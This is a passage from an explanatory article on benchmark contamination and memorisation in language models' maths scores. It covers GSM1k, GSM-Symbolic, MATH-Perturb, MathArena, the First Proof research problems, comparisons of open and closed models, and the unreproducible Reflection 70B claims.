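The grading method affected models' scores much more than the gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. When people, rather than a program, picked out the final answers, Claude 3 Opus rose from 82.5% to 95.2% on GSM1k, but its scores on the two sets stayed close. Scale AI used this method for its public leaderboard, where Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, scored 95.6% and a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.1%. The company retired the leaderboard in January 2025, by which time the best models scored too close to 100%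 for the test to separate them.

### Had the overfit models memorised GSM8K?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how probable each model considered the text of the GSM8K test problems. For a text of *c* characters, they calculated

(1/*c*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the *x*ᵢ are its tokens. They divided by characters because models split text into tokens in different ways. Models with larger gaps did tend to find the test more probable. In the first version, each extra point of gap went with a rise of 0.0079 in this measure. That sounds tiny, but it would make the whole text of a 200-character problem about five times as probable, since *e*^(0.0079 × 200) ≈ 4.9.

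The paper gives 0.36 as both a rank correlation and an *r*², which leaves the strength of the link unclear, since an *r*² of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6. The first version likewise gives 0.32 as both, with a *p*-value of 0.03. That *p*-value would require about 45 models if the correlation were 0.32, but only about 15 if it were √0.32, or 0.57. The team tested dozens of open models, so the reported number is almost certainly the correlation. If so, a correlation of 0.36 gives an *r*² of 0.13, and likelihood accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in how models rank by gap.

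Two models in particular don't fit the idea that leaked test problems caused the gaps. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test a relatively low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model that scores solutions step by step. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this reward model passed on information about correct solutions, even if Math-Shepherd never saw the problems. Llemma, by contrast, assigned the test a high probability but had hardly any gap. Its developers had found a couple of GSM8K problems in its training data, but a model trained on so much mathematical text might assign high probability even to word problems it had never seen.

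The Mixtral-8x22B results are just as puzzling, because the base model assigned the test the lowest probability of any model and the chat model assigned it the highest, yet their gaps in the first version were similar, at 9.2 and 9.9 points.

A model can score higher on GSM8K than on a rewritten version even if no test problems leaked into its training data. Developers can overfit a model to GSM8K by training it on many similar problems or by choosing the checkpoint with the best GSM8K score. A leak also doesn't guarantee a gap, since a few leaked problems may have no effect.

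Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps of leading models. The models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K, or their developers may have kept it out of the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

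A leak adds little to a score that is already high, which also favours the first explanation. GPT-4 solves about 92% of new problems, so memorising a leaked fifth of GSM8K would raise its score on that test by only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points, too little for GSM1k to detect reliably. The GSM1k results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4's score reflects real ability, but they don't show whether OpenAI kept GSM8K out of its training data.

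A model can memorise benchmark problems and still be able to reason. In the first version of the GSM1k paper, Phi-3-mini scored almost 10 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved over 68% of the GSM1k problems, about as many as a model with roughly 35 times the parameters.

### A school exam as an outside test

An easier option is to use an existing exam that developers haven't trained for. xAI used a Hungarian national high-school exam when it launched its Grok-1 model in 2023, and Li and colleagues later gave the same 33 problems to Xwin-Math. People graded the answers.

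GPT-4 scored 68%. Xwin-Math-70B scored 65% after fine-tuning on an even mixture of 480,000 GSM8K-style and MATH-style problems, 59% after the same number of MATH-style problems, and 22% after 480,000 GSM8K-style ones. The test has so few problems that each score has a standard error of up to about 9 points. These results don't show whether GPT-4 or the mixed model is better, but the model trained only on GSM8K-style problems did clearly worse than both.

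This result suggests that a high GSM8K score may not carry over to other mathematics. The same base model, fine-tuned on twice as many GSM8K-style problems, scored 90.6% on GSM8K, close to the 92.0% usually quoted for GPT-4. But a model trained in the same way did very badly on a high-school mathematics exam. The likely reason is narrow training. The exam covers topics that never come up in GSM8K, so a low score on it doesn't suggest that test problems leaked into the training data.

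The mixed model's 65% is encouraging because it was close to GPT-4's score on problems that nobody had used as seeds for the mixed model's training data. Li and colleagues conclude that their model shows no significant overfitting. The exam can't establish that, because nobody matched its difficulty to that of GSM8K or MATH, so we don't know what score to expect from a model that isn't overfit.

### Changing only the numbers

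Some researchers keep the original problems and change the numbers. In the baker problem, where the takings are *p*(*n* − *k*)/*b*, a program picks new values for *n*, *k*, *b* and *p*, makes sure the number of bags is a whole number, and calculates the new answer. The wording and method stay the same, so the problem should be about as hard as before, but a memorised answer will be wrong.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Srivastava and colleagues rewrote MATH problems by hand in 2024 as templates that can produce endless variants. Testers can use each variant in this "functional benchmark" once and then discard it. Models' scores fell by between 58% and 80% of their original value, so a model that solved half of the original problems would solve only 10% to 21% of the new ones.

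Later models haven't shown a drop nearly that large. Huang and colleagues found much smaller losses from simple edits to MATH's hardest problems. They regard this as a sign of progress, since the best model in the earlier study was GPT-4. But the two studies also used different problems, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues point out that templates cover only a tiny part of all possible problems. A model that has memorised the method for each MATH problem, but not the answers, could do well on every variant and still fail a new problem of the same difficulty. A functional benchmark can detect memorised answers, but detecting memorised methods also requires new problems, such as those in GSM1k.

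The best-known benchmark of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which uses templates made from GSM8K problems to vary the names and numbers. It has 100 templates with 50 variants each, which gives 50 different tests of 100 problems (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*). All 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers took this as a hint of contamination.

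The evidence is weaker than 25 out of 25 suggests. Averaging over 50 tests gives a precise score on the variants, but each model has only one score on the 100 original problems. For a model that solves 80% of them, that score has a standard error of up to 4 points. The models' results also aren't independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 questions. If the original numbers were slightly easier to work with than the random ones, every model would score lower on the variants, whether or not GSM8K was in its training data.

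In May 2026, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-examined 20 open-weight models with a method that takes these shared questions into account. In outline, such a model estimates the probability *p* of a right answer from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* + *δv* + *u*,

where *v* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u* is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each question. If *δ* is clearly negative, the change of wording and numbers has hurt the model. The paper concludes that many of the reported drops are statistically weak and that biases in the dataset explain part of them, though it also identifies some specific ways in which models fail.

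### Adding an irrelevant detail

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most widely quoted result from a different edit, adding a sentence that contains a number but has no bearing on the answer. Some models' scores fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released the altered problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote an extra sentence for each of about 1,000 variants. At first the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study.

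But many of the extra sentences did affect the answer, or could be read that way. One says that officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which changes his total. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 sentences to be irrelevant. One of these says that a worker took three unpaid days off in February, but the question is about a later month. On the problems containing these 117 sentences, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

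This is a good reason to doubt the original interpretation, but it doesn't fully replace the original study. With 117 problems, a model that solves 95% of them has a standard error of about 2 points, so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. A language model also chose which sentences to keep, and it may have thrown out the ones that confuse language models. When a second judge kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, the drop was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. Apple's sentences may have been better than the ones Opus 4.6 wrote, but nobody can check unless Apple releases them.

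### Changing the method

Huang and colleagues made two new versions of each of 279 problems from MATH's hardest level, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits and kept them as small as possible. A simple edit, usually to the numbers, leaves the original method working, while a hard edit looks just as minor but makes that method fail. Both edits change the answer, so a model can't get the problem right by repeating the original answer.

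For example, in one MATH problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The person in the middle now has to present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by reducing it to the original problem and answering 1/12.

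The table gives accuracy in percent, with one answer per problem and no code tools.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 37.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

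Qwen2.5-Math, the open model whose base version could complete more than half of MATH-500 from memory, beat GPT-4 Turbo by five problems on the originals. It was ten problems behind after the simple edits and 20 behind after the hard ones. With only 279 problems, none of these differences is conclusive, but we'd expect this reversal if Qwen's lead on the originals came partly from memory.

Scores on the hard edits are difficult to interpret. Every model lost points, but Huang and colleagues say the new problems are harder, so a person who had never seen MATH would also do worse on them. To separate memorisation from difficulty, the researchers read 20 wrong solutions to hard versions of problems that the model could otherwise solve. They estimated that memorisation caused 40% of such errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these cases, the model typically applied the original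 method without checking that it still worked.

Such errors make up about 20% of all the problems for o1-mini, so memorisation would account for about 8 of the 16 points it lost. The estimate is rough because it rests on few solutions and on the readers' judgment. It also concerns memorised methods, which a model could have learned from ordinary practice problems without seeing any of the test.

### Memory or brittle reasoning?

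A model may also fail an altered problem because its reasoning is brittle, even if it has memorised nothing from the test. It might handle small numbers well but fail on larger ones, or depend on familiar wording. On this view, a lower score on rewritten problems is evidence of weak reasoning rather than contamination.

If a model scores 82% on GSM8K and 75% on equally hard new problems, someone who wants to use it should expect 75%, whatever caused the gap. ConStat, a detection method that defines contamination by its effect on scores, is based on the same reasoning. But the cause matters when asking whether a developer trained on the test, or whether a better filter would have prevented the gap.

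One way to distinguish memorization from brittle reasoning is to make the same edits to problems the model has trained on and problems it hasn't. Brittle reasoning should lower scores on both groups, while memorization should lower them only on the first. Huang and colleagues' results allow this comparison because they report scores separately for problems from MATH's training and test sets.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple edit | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple edit |
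|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 42.7 | 35.4 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.2 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55.5 | 56.7 | 59.1 | 53.0 |

MetaMath-13B shows the clearest difference between training and test problems. It solved 53 of the 164 training problems, but only 12 after a simple edit. On the test problems, its number of correct answers went from six to nine after editing. Brittle reasoning can't explain why only the training score fell. The model had evidently memorised solutions to the training problems, which its developers were free to use, and there is no sign that it had memorised the test. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeekMath show a milder form of the same pattern.

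The comparison is less useful for Qwen2.5-Math, which did equally well on the original training and test problems. It had memorised either both sets or neither, and the completion experiments on its base version make both more likely. After simple edits, it failed only five of the 67 test problems it had solved, while GPT-4 Turbo failed seven of its 68. So even if Qwen had memorised the text of many test problems, it could apparently solve most of them without relying on memory. But with 115 test problems, a difference of a few points could be chance.

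*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests for brittle reasoning by changing the rules of arithmetic. It takes calculations from GSM8K and applies a new rule, such as adding 5 to every result, so that 123 + 10 equals 138. The model has to work out the rule from examples. About 20% of the questions have the same answer under the ordinary rules, so a model that ignores the examples still scores about 20%.

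With 64 examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.4%, hardly better than it would have done by ignoring the examples. GPT-5 scored 83.3%, and 96.4% when it got 512 examples and an explanation of the rule. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that training a model heavily on mathematics damages its general reasoning. The results for the two Qwen models fit that conclusion, but learning a strange rule from examples is a different skill from solving word problems, so a low score here doesn't mean that a model's GSM8K score is inflated.

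### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in the original test can also create or hide a gap. OpenAI's own check found disagreement on 1.7% of GSM8K problems. If the answer key is wrong for a share *e* of the test, a model that can solve a share *a* of sound problems will score about

(1 − *e*)*a*.

If 1.7% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that correctly solves 92% of the problems would score 90.4%, or 1.6 points too low. A model that has memorised the key also gets credit for reproducing its wrong answers, so a score very close to 100% on GSM8K is suspicious in itself.

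GSM1k probably contains fewer mistakes than GSM8K, because Zhang and colleagues threw out every problem on which two people disagreed. A model with no contamination should therefore do slightly better on GSM1k, and GPT-4 did, scoring 92.3% on GSM1k and 91.1% on GSM8K under the standard prompt. So if a model scores the same on both, its GSM8K score could still be inflated by a point or two. That is too little to matter for most models, but it is more than the 0.8 points by which WizardMath 70B beat OpenAI's reported score for GPT-4 on GSM8K.

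Some GSM8K problems have wrong or ambiguous answers, and these make up a large share of the few that the strongest models still get "wrong". GSM8K-Platinum, a 2025 revision of the test set, corrects or removes them, which makes differences between strong models easier to see. Its problems are otherwise the same as GSM8K's, so a model that has memorised the original test will still have an advantage.

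## How do open and closed models compare on new problems?

On new mathematics problems, open-weight models trail the best closed models by a moderate margin when only a short answer is required, and by a much wider margin when a proof is required. In October 2026, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of ten unpublished research problems, while the best system built on closed models solved nine. Open models have overtaken the 2023 version of GPT-4 on unseen problems, with signs of this by mid-2024 and clear evidence by February 2025.

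### Testing models on the latest contests

An easy way to get problems that a model hasn't seen is to wait for the next mathematics contest. Organisers write new problems every year and check that they are original, so a model that came out before the contest can't have trained on them. MathArena, a public leaderboard run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, uses these problems to test models. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven 2025 competitions.

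When a new contest appears, the team copies the problems from the official source and checks them for errors. It runs each model with the settings its developer recommends, without further tuning. The model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average share of correct answers. This is a pass@1 score because it averages all four answers instead of using the best one or a vote.

Grading has to be very accurate because the contests are short. If the grading program misreads a model's answers to one problem out of 30, the score drops by 3.3 points. MathArena's program converts each answer into an algebraic expression and checks whether it equals the answer in the key. A language model grades the answer separately, and a person looks at any case where the two disagree. For proofs, two experts grade each solution without knowing which model wrote it.

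A new contest can include problems that are already online in some form. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. One problem is to find the number bases *b* for which *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, and somebody had already asked that on Quora. The team says that these were mostly easier problems and didn't affect the overall results. Such problems could matter more for weak models, which score most of their points on easy problems. The same search found only one such problem in the 2025 HMMT, a harder contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

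The leaderboard also marks models that came out after a contest, since their developers could have trained them on it.

### Signs of contamination in AIME 2024

Balunovic and colleagues used human results to estimate how much contamination had inflated scores on the 2024 AIME. If models did better on the 2024 exam only because it was easier, people should have done better too. Suppose a student who beat 90% of entrants scored 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024. A model that scored 60% in 2025 should then score about 65% in 2024. If it scores 85%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 20 points.

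Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, perhaps because fewer developers include its problems in their training data.

For any single model, a difference of 10 to 20 points is weak evidence of contamination. Each year has only 30 problems, so the choice of problems alone could give the difference between a model's two scores a standard error of up to 13 points. All the models also faced the same problems, so if the 2024 exam happened to suit language models better than people, most of them would look contaminated. The 40-point difference is much harder to explain by either of these effects. Qwen2.5-Math could also complete several 2024 AIME problems from memory but none from 2025, which is separate evidence of contamination in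 Alibaba's models.

### How much can 30 problems show?

MathArena gives a margin of error with each score. It uses the usual standard-error formula but counts every answer separately, so a contest with 30 problems and four answers per problem gives 120 results. A score of 50% then has a 95% margin of about 9 percentage points either way.

This formula treats the four answers to a problem as independent, but a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. If all four answers were always right or wrong together, there would be only 30 independent results, and the margin would be 18 points. The true margin for a model's ability on other problems of the same kind lies between the formula's figure and 18 points. Balunovic and colleagues also repeated the test many times for a few models and found that the scores hardly varied. This is good evidence that random variation in the answers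 matters little, but it doesn't show how much the scores would change with 30 different problems.

The team compares two models with a permutation test. It randomly swaps the two models' results on about half the problems, then calculates the difference in their total scores. It repeats this many times and checks how often the random swaps produce a difference as large as the real one.

The leading models are often too close to rank. Across four short-answer contests in 2025, OpenAI's closed GPT-5 averaged 91.3% and its open-weight gpt-oss-120b 89.3%. GPT-5 could have ranked anywhere from first to fourth, and gpt-oss-120b anywhere from first to seventh. Both models came out after the contests, so their scores are weaker evidence about unseen problems than those of models released before the contests.

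### Open and closed models in 2026

By May 2026, the best models were scoring close to 100% on ordinary short-answer contests. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena team. The team had therefore added harder tests. The table gives scores in percent for some leading models.

| Model | Weights | Short-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
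|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 92.3 | 98.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82.3 | 95.2 | 67.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 85.8 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 78.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Open | 76.1 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 72.5 | 51.2 | 56.2 | 13.7 |

The USAMO is the American math olympiad, where contestants write six proofs. ArXivMath consists of short-answer questions based on recent research papers. For BrokenArXiv, the team alters a statement from a recent paper to make it false and asks the model to prove it. The model passes if it points out the mistake or says it can't give a proof.

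DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest open model, scored 16 points below GPT-5.5 on short-answer contests, 14 points below on ArXivMath, and 37 points below on the USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that closed models have a larger advantage on tasks that require more than a final answer.

That conclusion depends heavily on which closed model we choose. DeepSeek-v4-Pro did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the four tests, including the USAMO. On BrokenArXiv, the most striking difference is between GPT-5.5 and all the other models, open and closed. The MathArena team warns that its proof contests are too small to rank models reliably, and the USAMO's six problems are too few to measure a gap precisely.

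GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro both came out in late April 2026, after the contests in the table. MathArena can't guarantee that their developers hadn't trained them on these problems, but both developers had about the same opportunity to do so.

### Ten unpublished research problems

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids this uncertainty by using problems whose solutions nobody has published. Nature described the project's June 2026 round as the first test to combine research-level problems absent from training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The third round, in October, was the first to include a system built on an open-weight model.

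First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten problems from mathematicians who had already solved them with proofs of at most 12 pages. The problems came from fields ranging from topology to statistics. The organisers ran the systems themselves between 2 and 5 October, giving each 24 hours, one attempt per problem and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

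Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which later used the same problems to test another system. The table combines that paper's account of the results with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

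| System | Underlying models | Web search | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | No | 0 |

All the systems except GPT-6 Astra are harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check their work. Siege declined to answer five of the problems and solved three of the five it attempted. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors.

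### How many months behind?

Estimates from general tests suggest a much smaller gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In May 2026, the group found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones in capability by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the increase since October 2025 as slight.

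The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

A four-month lag would make Humanize's result very surprising. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems in First Proof's June round, four months before the October test. A system that solves 40% of such problems would fail all ten less than 1% of the time. The two rounds used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the lag was longer than four months.

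The reviewers' opinion also suggests a longer lag. They judged the open system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released K3 in July 2026, so if the reviewers are right, the model is more than seven months behind. They formed this impression by reading proofs rather than by measuring the lag, but it is probably a better guide than the scores of seven and zero. The gap in months may not be much larger than the gaps Epoch AI found for some other skills.

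The result may already be out of date. On 23 October, nine days after First Proof published its results, Moonshot announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model ranked above GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model may be much better at mathematics than K3, or general indexes may be poor measures of ability in research mathematics. First Proof's next round, in January 2027, should help distinguish these explanations, although it will test open and closed systems separately.

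### Is contamination the reason?

Contamination could make the gap look smaller on public tests than on new problems. Suppose that the same share *c* of a public test leaked to two models, and both now solve the same share *m* of the leaked problems. If they solve shares *a*₁ and *a*₂ of new problems, the difference between their public scores is

(1 − *c*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

If both models had seen the same fifth of the test and did equally well on those questions, a 30-point gap between them would shrink to 24 points. It would shrink further if the weaker model had seen more of the test than the stronger one.

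*How far behind are open models?* offers some evidence for this explanation. It finds that open models are four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. We would expect this pattern if leaked problems had raised open models' public scores more than closed models' scores, but also if the open models' developers had simply prepared them for well-known tests. The private benchmarks may also measure different skills, and with so few benchmarks of each kind, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

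However, contamination is unlikely to be the main reason for the First Proof result. If it were, open models should do badly on any new mathematics problem, but they were only about 15 points behind GPT-5.5 on MathArena's recent short-answer problems, including those based on research papers. The formula also supports this, because if both models had the same exposure, contamination could hide most of a gap only if most of the test had leaked.

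### Proofs, budgets and a single entrant

The need to write proofs probably explains more. In 2025, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, scored 89.2% on the AIME, a short-answer contest, slightly above the 87.5% of Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models then attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. Gemini got 13.3 of the 42 points and DeepSeek-R1 got 2.9. Six problems are too few for a precise comparison, but models with similar scores on short-answer problems can evidently have very different scores on proofs.

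One possible reason is that developers train models for mathematics with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a right answer even if the reasoning is flawed. Proofs also magnify small differences in reliability. If a proof has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will succeed in 67% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in only 12%.

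Open models can write good proofs in the right conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, run inside a program that generates and checks proofs, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The official jury graded the proofs, and the score would have placed the system among the top three human contestants.

Such results take a lot of computation. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training Nvidia's open Nemotron models for olympiad problems, describes a search that starts with 128 attempts at a proof. The model then checks each distinct proof 64 times, which can mean 8,192 checks in the first round. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks produce a readable score and all of those scores are perfect. Otherwise the search continues for up to eight rounds.

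Humanize's run cost about $2,000, so a small budget can't easily explain its failure. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. The amount of computation used in training may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Extra training may help most on the hardest problems, but these results don't test that.

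Humanize was also the only open entrant, so we can't separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and solved four problems, while GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven. Unless this difference was due to chance, a harness can make a model's results worse. Kimi K3 might have done better in a different harness.

Web access may also have made a difference. Of the five systems, only the three with the highest scores could search the web. No published solutions were available, but Howlett notes that models are good at finding obscure results in the literature, which can supply a missing step in a proof.

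Ten problems are enough to show that GPT-6 Astra did better than Humanize. On seven of them, Astra succeeded and Humanize failed, and the reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur less than 2% of the time. Siege's lead of three problems could easily be chance. The open system may still be able to solve some problems of this kind, despite scoring zero out of ten. If it could solve a quarter of them, it would have about a 6% chance of failing all ten.

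### Did open models overtake the GPT-4 of 2023?

Open models can beat GPT-4 on new problems, although the best evidence is slightly indirect because MathArena tested the newer and stronger GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4. The 2025 AIME and HMMT took place in February 2025, after all the models in this table came out. Scores are percentages. o1 is OpenAI's first full reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering.

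| Model | Released | Weights | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Closed | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | Open | 33.3 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 70.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | January 2025 | Open | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Closed | 81.7 | 48.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o by 58 points on the AIME. That is more than five standard errors, even if we count each problem only once and ignore repeated answers. DeepSeek-V3 led by 13 points, which is less certain at a little over one standard error by the same count, but it also led on HMMT. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4o on both contests.

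DeepSeek-R1 very likely beats the 2023 versions of GPT-4 on new contest problems too, because they would have to be far better than GPT-4o to match it. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on MATH, compared with 52.6% for the launch version of GPT-4, and Epoch AI's index also places GPT-4o above both 2023 versions. The index's margins of error overlap, but that hardly matters given the size of DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o.

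Open models may have caught up with GPT-4 earlier. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, and it tied with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo on the unseen grade-school problems of GSM1k. But both models scored too close to the maximum for us to infer much about harder mathematics.

Tests outside mathematics suggest a similar date. When Epoch AI tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. The questions were public by the time Llama 3.1 was released, so they could have been in its training data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise finds that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o by December 2024 on SemiAnalysis's combined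 measure of several benchmarks.

By the time open models were clearly ahead of GPT-4, closed models had improved again. OpenAI's o1 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME and about 7 points higher on HMMT.

These later results don't support the claims made in early and mid-2024 that particular models had beaten GPT-4. MathArena's published results don't include WizardMath, Xwin-Math or Skywork-Math, and DeepSeekMath 7B scored well below GPT-4 on GSM1k.

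## What does an independent check involve, and what can still go wrong?

In an independent check of a claim to beat GPT-4, an outsider tests the released weights, runs both models under comparable settings, publishes their answers, searches the training data if the developer has released it, and adds a test that neither developer has seen. Few claims go through all five steps. Each step detects a different kind of error, so a model can pass one and fail another.

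| Part of the check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test the released weights | Whether the public model reaches the announced score | Why it scores as it does |
| Run both models under comparable settings | Bugs and unequal conditions | Leaks, which raise the score again on every rerun |
| Publish the answers and logs | Grading mistakes and answers that break off early | Where the model learned an answer |
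| Search the training data | Leaked test problems | How much they raised the score |
| Add an unseen test | Whether the score holds on new problems | What caused any gap |

### A score that nobody could reproduce

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the New York startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said he had used synthetic data from another startup, Glaive, to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to look for mistakes in its own reasoning and correct them. He claimed the model beat GPT-4o on several tests, including GSM8K and MATH, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

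Shumer reported that Reflection scored 99.2% on GSM8K, or about 11 wrong answers in 1,319 problems. That was suspicious because OpenAI's own check suggests that about 22 of the problems are faulty, so a model that reasoned perfectly would probably have scored lower.

Within two days, outsiders were having trouble reproducing the scores. Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did no better on the multiple-choice test MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B, and much worse than Llama 3.1 70B (VentureBeat, 2024). Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights, and he gave Artificial Analysis access to a version on a private server. That version did better, though not as well as he had announced, and Artificial Analysis said it couldn't verify which model it was testing. New weights then appeared online, but The Decoder reports that they did much worse than the private version.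 Users also found signs that Reflection's online service was sometimes calling Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On 10 September, Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who had given him the scores, now said he couldn't reproduce them and didn't know whether they had been accurate or had come from contamination or a faulty set-up. A staff member at Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, deleted the benchmark chart and the "top open-source" claim from the model's page. The edit was titled *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*.

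Chaudhary published a fuller account about a month after the launch. He said his evaluation code had mishandled responses from an outside service, which inflated some scores, including those on GSM8K and MATH. VentureBeat (2024) lists the original and corrected scores as percentages.

| Test | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| MATH | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91 | 89.02 |
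| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13 | 87.63 |
| MMLU | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3 | 55.6 |

After the corrections, Reflection no longer beat GPT-4o at mathematics. The revised *WizardMath* paper gives GPT-4o 96.1% on GSM8K and 76.6% on MATH. Reflection's original scores were higher on both tests, but its corrected scores were roughly level on GSM8K and lower on MATH. Meta had reported 95.1% and 68.0% for Llama 3.1 70B itself, so the new training had added almost nothing on GSM8K and perhaps three points on MATH.

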